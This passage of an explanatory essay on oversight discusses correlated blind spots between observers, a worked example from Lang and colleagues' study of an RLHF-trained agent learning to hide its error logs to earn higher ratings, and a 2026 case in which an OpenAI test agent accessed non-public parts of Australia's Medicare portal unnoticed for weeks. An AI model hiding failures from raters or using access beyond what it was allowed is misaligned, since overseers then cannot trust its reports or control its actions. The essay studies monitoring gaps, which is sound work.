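The most useful number for choosing a second observer is the share of the first observer's misses that the second would catch. In the factory with 30 easy and 30 hard faults, each inspector finds 32.5% of all the faults, but the second finds only 21% of those the first missed, because most of them are hard. An inspector with a 25% chance of finding any fault, easy or hard, would find fewer faults overall but would be more useful as the second inspector, because she would catch 25% of the first one's misses. The inspector who specialises in mechanical faults would catch 44% of the electrical inspector's misses.

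To measure this share, an overseer needs to know about some faults that the first observer missed. She can plant faults, or wait for missed ones to show up in other ways, such as when a motor fails. The calculation leaves out faults that nobody ever discovers, so the measured share will usually be too high for the faults that are hardest to find.

Observers with different backgrounds may still search in the same way. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment attended universities on opposite sides of the country and had earlier degrees ranging from astronomy to management science, but they all had to solve the same geometry problem from the same specification. A shared specification is a particular risk because anything missing from it may be missing from every version of the program. A shared description of a scan, as in Shin's test of the critic, carries the same risk.

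A second observer is more likely to catch what the first missed if she has different evidence. A factory inspector who checks motors and temperatures can miss a leak that a plumber finds by checking pipes and water bills. The plumber may be no better an observer, but a leak that is hard to see on the factory floor can be obvious from a water bill.

Whether the second observer has seen the first's conclusion also matters. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors reading chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from a computer or a colleague. A doctor who reads an AI's report first may search only the areas it mentions. Reading the scan before the report would keep the two searches separate, though it takes longer.

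Engineers can deliberately make observers differ in useful ways. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers study how parts could fail together and then change the design to prevent it. An overseer could do the same by listing what both observers depend on, such as a form, a sensor or a set of training data, and changing at least one of those dependencies. This method will miss any dependency the overseer hasn't thought of.

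When two observers disagree, somebody still has to decide what to do. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the lights turned red. This is safe for a train, which can stop, but would not work for an aircraft in flight. It also offers no protection when both programs make the same mistake, because they then agree and the lights may stay green.

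### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

An overseer's blind spots can do more harm if the agent learns from her feedback. Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Lang and colleagues studied what happens when people see only part of what the agent did in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

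In one example, an agent installs software and a person judges its work from the log. The agent has installed a driver and can now try to install a second program or stop. A successful installation leaves a message in the log. A failed one leaves an error, unless the agent has hidden its error messages, in which case the log is empty. An empty log could therefore mean that the agent stopped or that it tried and failed.

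As a hypothetical example of how the ratings can go wrong, suppose the second installation works half the time. Success is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and a failure breaks something and is worth −3. A person who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure, so she rates the log 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6.

| What the agent does | True value on average | Rating on average |
|---|---|---|
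| Stops | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tries, with errors visible | −1 | −1 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | −1 | 0.2 |

Stopping is best, but hiding the errors gets the highest rating, so training on these ratings would teach the agent to try the installation and hide any failure. The agent only has to do more of what gets good ratings, without understanding what the person believes or intending to mislead her.

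The person needs better evidence, such as a list of the commands that the agent ran. She could also check the computer itself in some randomly chosen cases. If she continued to rate the unchecked logs as before, she would have to check about 44% of cases before stopping got a better average rating than hiding errors. Being more suspicious wouldn't solve the problem, because if she assumed that every empty log hid a failure, an agent that rightly stopped would always get −3, while one that hid its errors would average −1.

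Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when an agent makes people overestimate how well it has done, and "overjustification" when it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, for example by producing more detailed logs than the task warrants. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gets the best possible ratings must do one or both. The person in their software example considers only explanations that fit what she saw, so she is not especially gullible.

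The theorem is about an agent that has fully learned to maximise its ratings. Real training may stop well before that point or include other tests. Lang and colleagues also show that if designers know exactly what the raters saw and how they interpreted it, the designers can sometimes use the ratings to work out what the raters wanted. In other cases, several goals would produce the same ratings, so no amount of feedback of the same kind would show which one is right. The designers would also have to know what the raters missed, and the designers may have missed it too.

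### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A case from 2026 shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed even when a company keeps records of them. In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, and one of the model's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, but the model gained access to non-public parts of a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the model lacked the full set of safeguards used in its public products, and that the company had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

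Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
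| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. It found out only because its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, which led it to review billions of earlier training and testing runs for other affected organisations. Like the seaweed farmers, whose plots contained the data they needed, OpenAI had held evidence of the access in its records since June, but nobody had looked for it.

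The same review found activity involving three other Australian public bodies, though some of it concerned only information already public. Several cases of the same kind suggest a blind spot more strongly than a single case would. Why OpenAI had missed them is less clear. Its staff may not have thought a research task could lead to such activity, or they may have considered the possibility and decided that so many runs were not worth searching.

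The Australian government didn't notice either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI had records of the agent, while Services Australia had different evidence because it ran the website, but having two possible observers didn't help when neither was looking for this kind of access.

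The delay after 12 August had other causes. OpenAI had noticed the incident by then but took another 29 days to tell the agency. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked daily, and they saw the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. In the email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. By the end of September, it was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved from the agency. Presumably its review had not yet found this when the email was sent.

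The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company would add monitoring while it trains new models. The company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. This review can find earlier cases like the Medicare one because staff now know to look for them, but it is less likely to find a kind of incident that nobody at the company has thought of.
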